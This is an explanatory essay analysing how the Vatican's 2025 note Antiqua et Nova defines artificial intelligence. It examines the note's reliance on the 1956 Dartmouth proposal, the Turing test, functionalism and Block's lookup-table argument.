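# How the Vatican's Antiqua et Nova defines artificial intelligence and uses the 1956 Dartmouth project

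## What is Antiqua et Nova, and what does it say artificial intelligence is?

*Antiqua et Nova* is a Vatican document of January 2025 on the relationship between artificial intelligence (AI) and human intelligence. Two departments, called dicasteries, of the Roman Curia, the Catholic Church's central administration, issued it jointly. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith oversees Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education is responsible for Catholic schools and universities and for the Church's dialogue with the arts and sciences. The Latin title means "ancient and new" and comes from the document's first sentence, which alludes to the householder in Matthew's Gospel who brings new things and old out of his store. The document is formally a "note", with 117 numbered paragraphs and 215 footnotes. Most of it is ethical guidance, but before giving that guidance it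 defines AI, starting from a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956.

### Standing, readers and plan

Pope Francis approved the note and ordered its publication on 14 January 2025, at an audience with the four men who signed it. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça headed the two departments, and Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe were secretaries in them. They dated the note 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian from whom they take much of their account of intelligence.

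A note ranks well below an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name, but above a discussion paper. Under *Donum Veritatis*, a 1990 instruction from the Vatican's doctrinal office, that office's texts share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority if he has expressly approved them. Catholics owe such teaching serious assent, though it is not an infallible definition. That authority concerns faith and morals, so the pope's approval adds no support to claims about the history of computing or how a program learns from data, which depend entirely on the evidence for them. Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), has since devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican released it ten days later, so the note is no longer the Church's weightiest text on the subject.

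Antiqua et Nova is primarily for people who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. It is also for a wider public that shares its conviction that technology should serve the person and the common good. Neither group consists of engineers, which partly explains the level of the technical passages. A reader such as a bishop needs only a rough idea of what machine learning is, and a page may be enough to explain it.

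After a short introduction, part II of Antiqua et Nova (paragraphs 7 to 12) asks what AI is. Part III (13 to 35) sets out what the Christian tradition means by intelligence and ends with a passage on the limits of AI. The note then turns to ethics, first as general principles (36 to 48) and then case by case, from labour and schools to war and worship (49 to 107), before some closing reflections. Paragraph 12 explains that this order was chosen because how one defines "intelligence" shapes how one understands the relation between human thought and the machine. Several of the later conclusions depend on the note's account of what AI is, and a reader who rejected that account would have little reason to accept that only a human being is a moral agent (39) or that no AI application can really feel empathy (61). Other concerns, such as a few companies holding too much power (53) or the water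 and electricity that computing consumes (96), would be just as pressing if machines turned out to think.

### Paragraphs 7 to 9, step by step

Part II of Antiqua et Nova begins by saying that the concept of intelligence in AI has changed over time, draws on several disciplines, and has origins that go back centuries. The first person it names there is John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who organised the 1956 workshop. It credits him with the first definition it gives, that the problem of AI is to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A footnote traces the wording to the workshop's funding proposal of 31 August 1955. According to the document, the workshop launched a programme of research into machines that could perform tasks associated with the human intellect. The document's main objection to the field's idea of intelligence later concerns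 this focus on behaviour and tasks.

Paragraph 8 of Antiqua et Nova covers the period since 1956. It notes that research advanced rapidly, without mentioning specific events, and then describes current systems. These are "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one task or a limited range of tasks. The examples are translating languages, predicting the path of a storm, classifying images, answering questions and generating pictures on request. A single chatbot can now do most of these tasks.

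Antiqua et Nova says that most contemporary AI systems, and machine-learning systems in particular, rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. A translation program that works by deduction, for example, applies a dictionary and a grammar step by step to turn an English sentence into a French one. If the rules are right, so is the result. A statistical program starts from millions of sentences that people have already translated. Its makers adjust its internal numbers until its output fits those examples, and it then produces the likeliest rendering of a new sentence. That rendering may be wrong, but the program can handle idioms for which nobody wrote a rule. Antiqua et Nova similarly describes AI as analysing large datasets to identify patterns, from which it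 can "predict" outcomes and propose new approaches.

This is a sound one-line description of AI in early 2025, and "most" qualifies it properly. It seems slightly at odds with paragraph 31, which describes AI as confined to a "logical-mathematical framework". The two statements are compatible if they concern different levels. A translation program makes statistical guesses, but the digital computer running it calculates those guesses by arithmetic that follows fixed rules at every step. Antiqua et Nova does not explain this, and a reader could conclude that AI both is and is not a matter of logic.

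Antiqua et Nova then credits the progress to a handful of techniques. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. Unsupervised machine learning finds structure in unlabelled data. Evolutionary algorithms generate many candidate solutions, keep the best, vary them at random and repeat. The document also credits specialised processors, chips that do the necessary arithmetic quickly. It says these advances together let AI systems respond to several kinds of human input, adapt to new situations and suggest solutions that their programmers did not anticipate.

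The selection is slightly odd. Evolutionary algorithms played only a small part in the systems that made AI famous in the years before the note. Supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer with each training example, is missing. Yet it is behind much of the image recognition and medical diagnosis that Antiqua et Nova cites in paragraph 9 as fields where AI can augment or even supersede human work.

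Paragraph 9 of Antiqua et Nova defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not yet exist, as a single system able to operate across all cognitive domains and perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intellectual capacities. Antiqua et Nova attributes both ideas to other people, saying that "many researchers" aspire to AGI and that "some" argue it could reach superintelligence or, through biotechnology, contribute to "super-longevity". Some people fear that such developments could eclipse the human person, while others welcome the prospect. A footnote sorts these attitudes into transhumanism, the view that technology will let people overcome their biological limits, and posthumanism, the view that technology will change people so much that "human" may no longer be the right word. Antiqua et Nova rejects both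 for treating the body as an obstacle. Its definition of AGI changes slightly in paragraph 104, where AGI is a hypothetical AI that would "match or surpass" human intelligence, which overlaps with the definition of superintelligence in paragraph 9.

### What the summary leaves out

The largest gap in the history is the half-century after Dartmouth. For much of that time, leading researchers built programs from hand-written rules and logical deduction. Paragraph 8 contrasts this approach with current practice, but readers who don't know this history can't tell why the contrast is worth mentioning. Progress was also uneven. Funding and confidence collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, slumps that researchers call "AI winters".

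Antiqua et Nova also never explains how large language models work, which is a stranger omission. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built around one. Later parts of the note mention chatbots and "generative AI", but the note names large language models only once, in paragraph 96, in a passage about how much data and computing power they need. Lack of time cannot be the reason, because ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and the drafters were still adding references in the autumn of 2024. They consulted the Dartmouth proposal online on 21 October, and they cite a papal speech of 15 November.

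Antiqua et Nova does not mention reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and changes to score higher next time. By the time the note came out, AI companies were routinely using this method to shape chatbots' answers according to people's ratings, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had used it to train models that work through a problem at length before answering.

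These gaps matter, even in a sketch for parents and pastors, because Antiqua et Nova bases other claims on it. Paragraph 31 contrasts human growth through lived experience with machine learning from "vast datasets" of recorded human experience and knowledge, and paragraph 105 describes AI as "trained on human-generated material". That is a fair description of how a language model begins, but not of some systems trained by reinforcement learning. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called AlphaZero to play chess above the level of any human. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned from games it played against itself. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general claim that AI only reworks what people have already recorded, though the contrast with human development still holds because AlphaZero had no body or childhood.

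### Rules for words

Antiqua et Nova defines its vocabulary with unusual care, and it cites the philosopher Martin Heidegger for the idea that language shapes understanding. Its broadest rule is in footnote 7, attached to the word "predict", which says that terms describing what AI does are "used figuratively" and should not make the machine sound human. Under footnote 12, anyone who attributes "thinking" to machines must make clear that this means calculative thinking, not critical thinking, and "logical thinking" in a machine likewise means only computational logic. The document uses "bias" to mean systematic error that may disadvantage some group of people, not the numerical parameter of the same name in a neural network, and "the cloud" to mean physical servers. In paragraph 59, Antiqua et Nova criticizes practitioners' own language for often blurring the line between human and machine.

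Footnote 7 helps prevent careless reading, but it covers words that raise different issues. "Predict" is an ordinary technical term in statistics, where nobody imagines that a formula for predicting next year's harvest has expectations, so calling the word figurative changes little. Calling "learn" or "choose" figurative matters more, because people dispute whether machines literally do those things. The footnote clarifies how the drafters mean their words but cannot settle that dispute. The case for their usage has to come from the argument about intelligence in parts II and III.

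At the end of part III, in its best-known sentence on the subject, Antiqua et Nova concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35). Footnote 70 accepts "Artificial Intelligence" as a technical term for the technology and adds that people also use it for the field of study. But Antiqua et Nova rejects reading the two words literally, as one reads "artificial light". Artificial light is real light, whereas an artificial flower is not a real flower, and on Antiqua et Nova's view AI is closer to the flower. Being a product of human intelligence does not settle the question, however, because a lamp is also a product of human intelligence and its light is real.

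### Where the vocabulary comes from

Francis had already used much of this language. The earliest text on AI that part II of *Antiqua et Nova* draws on is his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), which the Vatican published in mid-December 2023. Part II cites it on AI's rapid advance and its capacity to produce unforeseen solutions. The message also notes that science and technology have no single agreed definition of AI. In an unofficial translation quoted in *Human intelligence* (Sermig, 2024), an article from a Catholic community in Turin, the term covers a variety of sciences, theories and techniques for making machines "reproduce or imitate" human cognitive abilities. Paragraph 8 of *Antiqua et Nova* has close parallels to both points. It acknowledges that definitions of intelligence vary within AI research, and it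 describes AI as "mimicking" some of the cognitive processes of human problem-solving.

*Antiqua et Nova* takes its doubt about the name from a message that followed within weeks, written for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. Paragraph 35 is built around a remark quoted from that message, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (Francis, 2024), that the very use of the word "intelligence" for these systems "can prove misleading". The phrase "wisdom of the heart", which appears at the start and the end of the note, comes from the same message.

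In June 2024, Pope Francis spoke about AI to G7 leaders at their summit in southern Italy. Paragraph 46 of Antiqua et Nova quotes his statement that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or "statistical inferences", whereas human beings can also decide in their hearts. The drafters may well have based the contrast between deduction and statistics in paragraph 8 on his similar distinction between criteria and statistical inferences. They also cite the address for the principle that decisions must stay with people and for the claim that a technology carries the worldview of those who developed it.

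The remaining source is *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a book by an AI research group in the culture department's Centre for Digital Culture. Footnote 14 cites pages 43 to 144 on the theology of the person, and footnote 98 cites pages 147 to 253 on ethics. The book covers these subjects in the same order as the note, probably not by coincidence, since one of the two departments that issued the note sponsored the book.

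In paragraphs 7 to 9, Antiqua et Nova cites only one text by computer scientists, the Dartmouth proposal, which was 69 years old when the note appeared. To describe how present-day systems work, the note cites only Church sources, Pope Francis's peace message and his G7 address.

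## Does the note represent the Dartmouth project accurately?

McCarthy wrote the sentence that Antiqua et Nova quotes as his definition of the AI problem. But he almost certainly wrote it after the workshop, to introduce a mailing list, and not in the funding proposal that the note cites. The proposal rests on a different and bolder claim, which the note never quotes.

### The source of the quoted sentence

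In footnote 5, *Antiqua et Nova* credits "J. McCarthy, et al." with the sentence about making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and cites a copy of the proposal on a Stanford website. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) was a request to the Rockefeller Foundation for money. Its four authors were McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, the manager of information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory.

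A full transcription that circulates online has the plan, the budget and a research statement from each author. Three more pages follow under the heading "People interested in the artificial intelligence problem", and they contain the quoted sentence. It begins "For the present purpose", which Antiqua et Nova omits. The purpose was to let the people on the list know who else wanted documents on the subject. McCarthy promised them copies of the report of the summer project and explained that they had "participated in or visited" it or that he knew of their interest. This must have been written later than August 1955, because the first participants arrived more than nine months after that.

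Other details narrow the list's date. It gives Shannon's address as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whereas the proposal has him at Bell. It also places Herbert Gelernter at IBM, where he started work in September 1956, according to McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on the papers of a participant who took notes all summer. She reports that McCarthy sent Ray Solomonoff a preliminary list of participants, visitors and interested people after the project. She dates that list to September 1956 and counts 47 names, the same number as on the appended list. The Computer History Museum also catalogues McCarthy's *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (1956) as a separate document.

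A description of the original typescript supports the same conclusion. *AI Magazine* reprinted part of the typescript as McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues' *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (2006), and described the whole as 17 pages and a title page, with the proposal followed by the four authors' qualifications and interests. That description includes no mailing list, so presumably someone who transcribed the proposal later added the list at the end. The drafters, working from a web copy, may have had no sign that the list was a separate document.

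Specialists have made the same mistake. Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007), a study of the field's origins, attributes the sentence to the 1955 document. Even Grace Solomonoff, citing a later history, prints it as part of the proposal, though she adds in a footnote that Ray Solomonoff's copy lacks it.

The note credits McCarthy alone, although four people wrote the proposal it cites. If the sentence comes from McCarthy's own mailing list, that credit is correct and the error is in the document cited. Otherwise, the note makes a common mistake, since Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* also calls the document "his proposal". Calling McCarthy the organiser is close enough, because the summer study was his idea. "Dartmouth University" is a minor mistake for Dartmouth College.

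### What the four authors proposed

McCarthy and colleagues proposed a two-month, ten-man study. It rested on a conjecture: people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This Dartmouth conjecture is a claim about intelligence itself, including human intelligence, and it would be false if some feature of intelligence couldn't be described that precisely. A working definition can't be false in that way, only more or less useful.

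The authors then listed seven aspects of the problem:

1. *Automatic computers.* Existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the authors thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them.
2. *Language.* The authors speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. To form a generalisation, on this view, is to admit a new word along with rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences.
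3. *Neuron nets.* How could one arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts?
4. *The size of a calculation.* If a machine can check answers to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in turn. That is usually far too slow, so the authors wanted a measure of a method's efficiency.
5. *Self-improvement.* They expected this of "a truly intelligent machine".
6. *Abstraction.* They wanted to classify its types and find ways for a machine to form abstractions from sensory and other data.
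7. *Randomness and creativity.* Here they offered another conjecture, which they called attractive but "clearly incomplete". Creative thinking, they suggested, differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by an injection of randomness, with intuition to guide it.

The individual statements are more mixed. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and to develop brain models in step with the simple environments they would adapt to. Minsky described a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions in the model before acting. This preliminary work would make its actions seem clever, even "imaginative". Rochester's topic was originality. He borrowed the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that people think by running little "engines" in the brain that simulate the world, and he supposed that a hard new problem forces a person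 to modify the engine, partly at random. To get a machine to do this, he thought one could either find out how the brain does it and copy that, or choose problems that demand originality and write programs to solve them. He had put most of his own effort into studying the brain. McCarthy proposed an artificial language in which a machine could make conjectures and refer to its own progress, as speakers of English can.

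Minsky and Rochester cared a good deal about how a machine gets its results. In paragraph 11, however, the drafters complain that AI's test of intelligence is whether a system produces appropriate responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated". At a fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, McCarthy described early AI as an attack on behaviourism, the dominant school of psychology in the 1950s, which studied observable behaviour and distrusted talk of inner processes. The plan also contains behavioural language. Minsky began from a machine that learns by trial and error from signals of success and failure, and Rochester's alternative to studying the brain was to see which problems a program could solve. The sentence from the mailing list includes only this behavioural strand of the plan.

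Paragraph 11 also lists what is left out when "behavior" means only the performance of particular intellectual tasks: abstraction, emotions, creativity, and the aesthetic, moral and religious sensibilities. The drafters are discussing the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether a questioner can tell its answers from a person's, but they present the test as typical of the field's approach. They have a point about emotions and about moral and religious sensibility, since the Dartmouth proposal included no work on them. Shannon mentioned writing music, but only as one of the advanced activities he meant to approach by easy stages. However, abstraction and creativity were two of the proposal's seven problems, and Rochester's whole statement was about originality.

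The drafters could reply that the Dartmouth proposal meant less by these words. In paragraph 13, abstraction "grasps the nature and meaning of things", while at Dartmouth it meant sorting data, or adding a word and some rules for its use. Footnote 40 ties creativity to an original viewpoint on reality, and says that its full realisation depends on a personal subject. Footnote 12 goes further and calls human thought a creative process that "eludes programming", which contradicts the hope behind the seventh problem. So the Dartmouth researchers had not overlooked abstraction and creativity, but they and the drafters disagree about what these are and whether a program could have them.

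### What happened in 1956

The proposal is the earliest known text to use the term "artificial intelligence". The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* qualifies this with "apparently", and McCarthy vaguely recalled having seen the phrase before, though nobody has found where. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, for which Shannon wanted a modest title. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently, so he wanted a name for the summer study that would "nail the flag to the mast". According to Grace Solomonoff, he also wanted to avoid cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and its assertive founder, Norbert Wiener. The word "intelligence", which Francis thought could mislead people about today's systems,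 stated a goal in 1955, when there were very few programs anyone could have misapplied it to.

The authors asked for $13,500, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave them about half. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, told McCarthy that the field was still hard to grasp clearly and merited "a modest gamble". McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that the grant was $7,500, and he doubted that the group spent all of it. The money came through only in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer.

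In May 1956 McCarthy told Morison to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and two of the eleven never came. Ray's notes list 20 people who attended over about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Many came for a day or less. Daily sessions had between three and about eight people, and only four were there in the week of 16 July. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about working together on chess, but no joint project followed. Ray recorded that the engineer Julian Bigelow was "tolerant of chess", Rochester would go along with it if there was nothing better, and Minsky was "very much against".

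Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came only briefly but had the most to show. With Cliff Shaw, they had designed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used rules of thumb to guide its search instead of trying every possible step. In his 2006 memoir, *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy calls the pair "the stars of the show" and recalls that they compared the program's output with records of students manipulating strings of logical symbols by given rules. They would have had little reason to make that comparison unless they cared whether the program worked as people do, as well as whether its answers were correct. The program owed little to the workshop. Cordeschi dates a complete simulation by hand, in which people carried out the program's steps, to December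 1955. A computer running the program printed its first proof in August 1956.

McCarthy promised a report on the summer in his mailing list, but none appeared. Ray Solomonoff listed among the benefits of attending that he "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is". In 2006, McCarthy wrote that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized at Dartmouth", and that the main result was the concept of AI as a branch of science. Mitchell judges the meeting slightly more generously in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, writing that it produced no dramatic advance but set the new field apart from related efforts and defined its main areas of work. The note's statement that the workshop "launched a research program" is fair if it means that people took away a name and a shared aim, but they were not a team with an agreed method.

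### Dartmouth as an origin

Historians have doubts about treating the workshop as the birth of AI. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Kline (2011) uses unpublished archives to trace the workshop's complicated relations with cybernetics and automata studies. Grace Solomonoff cites him for the phrase "a piece of AI mythology".

Cordeschi describes some of what preceded the Dartmouth proposal. In 1952 Anthony Oettinger, then at Cambridge, published an account of two programs that could learn in a simple way. One simulated a child on a shopping trip. It tried shops at random until it found the required article, stored the location, and went straight to that shop the next time. It also stored the location of other goods it came across on the way. In March 1955, five months before the proposal, a convention of radio engineers included a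 symposium on machines that would simulate the behaviour of the human brain. Rochester sat on the panel and Minsky joined the discussion.

All this does little harm to the note. Antiqua et Nova traces the origins of AI's concept of intelligence "back centuries" and calls the workshop "a significant milestone". That is a more cautious claim than the one on the plaque at Dartmouth, which commemorates the founding of AI as a research discipline.

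### What the choice of quotation does to the argument

Quoting a behavioural definition was a reasonable choice. Oettinger had already described machine intelligence in terms of functions that people attribute to intelligent behaviour when living organisms perform them. Cordeschi sees this as anticipating the sentence by McCarthy that the drafters quoted. McCarthy's wording is also short and clear, and it applies equally well to a 1956 logic program and a chatbot because it doesn't specify how the machine works.

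In paragraph 10, Antiqua et Nova criticises a presumption it says is common among AI researchers, that the activities of the human mind "can be broken down into digitized steps" for machines to replicate. It cites no one who held this view, and footnote 10 attributes it to a "functionalist perspective" without naming a functionalist. Yet the Dartmouth proposal, which the note cites three paragraphs earlier, openly puts forward a very similar conjecture in its second sentence. That conjecture requires only a precise description and doesn't mention digital steps. But under its first problem, the proposal adds that a computer can simulate any machine that does a job. Together, the two claims come close to the presumption in paragraph 10.

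The Dartmouth proposal also uses "simulate" where Antiqua et Nova uses "replicate". A program can simulate a storm without producing any rain, and paragraph 32 of Antiqua et Nova grants that AI can simulate aspects of human reasoning. A person could therefore accept the whole Dartmouth conjecture and still agree with the drafters of the note that machines do not think. The Dartmouth proposal doesn't keep to this distinction, because it also refers to a truly intelligent machine. If the drafters had quoted the conjecture, they would have had to say whether they reject the claim that people can describe every feature of intelligence exactly, or the claim that a machine running such a description would be intelligent. Footnote 12 suggests that they reject both, but only in one sentence.

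Unlike the behavioural definition, the conjecture also raises the question of what exactly people have to describe when they build present systems. If they have to describe the skill itself, machine learning has bypassed the conjecture, since nobody wrote out a complete account of translation before training a program to translate. But the conjecture also covers "every aspect of learning". If an exact description of a way to learn is enough, a training procedure qualifies, and the success of machine learning supports the conjecture. Antiqua et Nova contrasts statistical inference with logical deduction in paragraph 8, so its readers would have been well placed to consider this question.

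The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth project wanted to find out how thinking works and describe it exactly enough to program. A reader who goes from a founder's definition in paragraph 7 to the complaint in paragraph 11 that intelligence in AI is judged by responses alone will probably conclude instead that the field began with that idea. Antiqua et Nova may still be right that performing tasks is not the same as being intelligent, but the history of Dartmouth supports this point less than paragraph 7 implies.

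## Why does the note deny that performing tasks amounts to intelligence, and does its argument hold?

The Vatican drafters make their case against machine intelligence in paragraphs 10 to 12 and 29 to 35 of the note, with a long account of human intelligence in between. They don't set it out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People assume that "intelligence" means the same thing in humans and in AI (paragraph 10).
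2. In humans, the word names a faculty of the whole person (10 and 26).
3. In AI, it names an ability to produce suitable responses, however the system produces them (10 and 11).
4. The shared word therefore misleads people (35).
5. AI can perform sophisticated tasks, but it cannot think (12).

Step 5 makes a claim about machines, but steps 1 to 4 are about a word and could all be true of a machine that does think.

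*Antiqua et Nova* takes its own account of intelligence mainly from Aquinas, who held that one intelligence works in two ways. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, such as seeing that a whole is bigger than its part. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning, such as proving a theorem line by line. According to paragraph 14, the grasp comes first and the reasoning rests on it. The note adds that body and soul form a single nature, that people exercise intelligence in relationships, and that intelligence draws them towards truth and finally towards God. Its examples include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say.

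### Three meanings of "functional"

The Vatican's note uses "functional" and "functionalist" for three separate ideas, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

Paragraph 11 is about judging a system by its output alone. Its example is the Turing test, from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the questioner sees only typed answers.

Functionalism in the philosophy of mind considers how a system's inner states are organised, as well as what the system does. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam laid the groundwork for it in *Minds and Machines* (1960), where he compared mental states with the states of a computing machine. A toy device described by Turing illustrates the idea. A wheel clicks round through three positions, one a second, unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in the third. Position two is defined by its role: the lamp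 is dark, and it will light next if nobody touches the lever. Cogs could fill that role, and so could a clerk with a notebook. A second wheel might have six positions and a lamp that lights at the third and the sixth. The two devices would look the same from outside, so anyone who judges by output must treat them alike. A functionalist can distinguish them because their inner states are organised differently. Functionalists define pain in the same way, as whatever state injury typically causes and which in turn causes distress and a wish for it to stop.

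Footnote 10 describes the functionalist as someone who reduces the mind to its functions and assumes that physics or mathematics can entirely quantify them. The first claim is a fair, if unfriendly, summary of functionalism, but the theory doesn't need the assumption about quantification. Putnam remarked in 1967 that functionalism is compatible with dualism, since a soul could also have states with the right causal roles. He later gave up functionalism for other reasons.

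Paragraph 34 uses "functionalist perspective" in yet another sense, to mean valuing people by the work they can do. Antiqua et Nova objects that an unborn child or an unconscious patient has full human dignity, but a functionalist about the mind can agree completely. The note also warns that equating human intelligence with AI encourages people to value each other by output. That may be true, and it is a reason to be careful with the comparison, but it has no bearing on whether machines think.

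### One answer from three sources

In Turing's paper, a machine has written Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and an examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Suppose a lookup table, a language model and a person all give this answer.

The lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argues that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its next line. After the questioner's next sentence, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine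 would pass an hour's Turing test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply.

| Standard | Lookup table | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Intelligent, if the replies stay this good | The same | The same |
| Block | Not intelligent | Depends on how it arrives at its replies | Intelligent |
| Functionalism | Not intelligent, as it lacks the inner states | Depends on the causal roles of its states | Intelligent |
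| Vatican note | Does not think | Does not think | Thinks |

The example supports the complaint in paragraph 11 that it matters how a system generates its responses. But Block's conclusion is much weaker than the note's, because he rules out one kind of inner process without requiring the human kind. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like people but processed information quite differently. He also answers the objection that every machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. This counts against the contrast in paragraph 35 between a product of human intelligence and a form of it.

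The language model is therefore harder to judge. It might have memorised this exchange, since Turing's paper is easy to find online, so a careful examiner would ask something new. If the model handles new questions by some general method, it is unlike Block's machine. But Block admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence needs, so his argument doesn't settle whether the model is intelligent.

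Critics have also attacked Block's example itself. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no memorising machine could pass the test. If the questioner has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation can go 10^90 ways, far too many to store in a universe with about 10^80 observable atoms. Any machine people could build would have to do something cleverer than look up its answers. That makes good conversation strong evidence of intelligence, though Block could reply that he was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, the example gives no reason to examine a machine's inner processes when judging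 its intelligence.

### What Turing proposed, and what happened when people tried it

Paragraph 11 is only partly right about the Turing test. Turing judged machines by their written answers alone, but he offered no definition of intelligence. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail, because it thinks so differently from a person. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. People sometimes mistake that prediction for a pass mark.

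Antiqua et Nova also says that "behavior" in Turing's test covers only specific intellectual tasks. But Turing chose typed questions because they could introduce almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include writing a sonnet, doing a sum and solving a chess problem. He left the body out so that a machine would not be penalised for its appearance.

Turing also answered the objections that a machine lacks feelings or a soul. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that one could be certain that a machine felt anything only by being the machine. The same is true of other people, and we get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". To the claim that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, he answered that this limits God's power, since God could give an elephant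 a soul if he saw fit. Antiqua et Nova cites Turing's paper in footnote 11 but answers neither point, although paragraph 17 assigns the intellect's power of transcendence to the soul. A follower of Aquinas could reply that the soul is the form of a living body, what makes it the living thing it is, and so God could not simply place a human soul in a computer.

Two months after the note appeared, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported an experiment with Turing's three-player game. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, a questioner chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then said which was the person. Questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of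 its games when it was told to act like a shy 19-year-old who knows internet slang. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was picked in 56 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked in only 36 per cent and Llama 3.1 in 38 per cent. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was picked in 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, also without a persona, in 21 per cent.

These results partly support the drafters. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. There is good evidence for this, since one model had to hide its knowledge to win and a 1960s program fooled almost a quarter of questioners. But the results count against the idea that the test covers only intellectual tasks. Questioners asked about knowledge or reasoning in just 12 per cent of games, and they probed social and emotional qualities, such as humour and opinions,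 in half of all games.

### Does the field define intelligence by tasks?

The drafters would have found better support for paragraph 10 in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) than in the Turing test. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most. An environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Earning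 0.8 in the first adds 0.1 to an agent's score, while earning the maximum of 1 in the second adds less than 0.001. IBM's Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander also objects that the score depends on which reference computer one uses to measure program length, and that it depends almost entirely on environments of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex.

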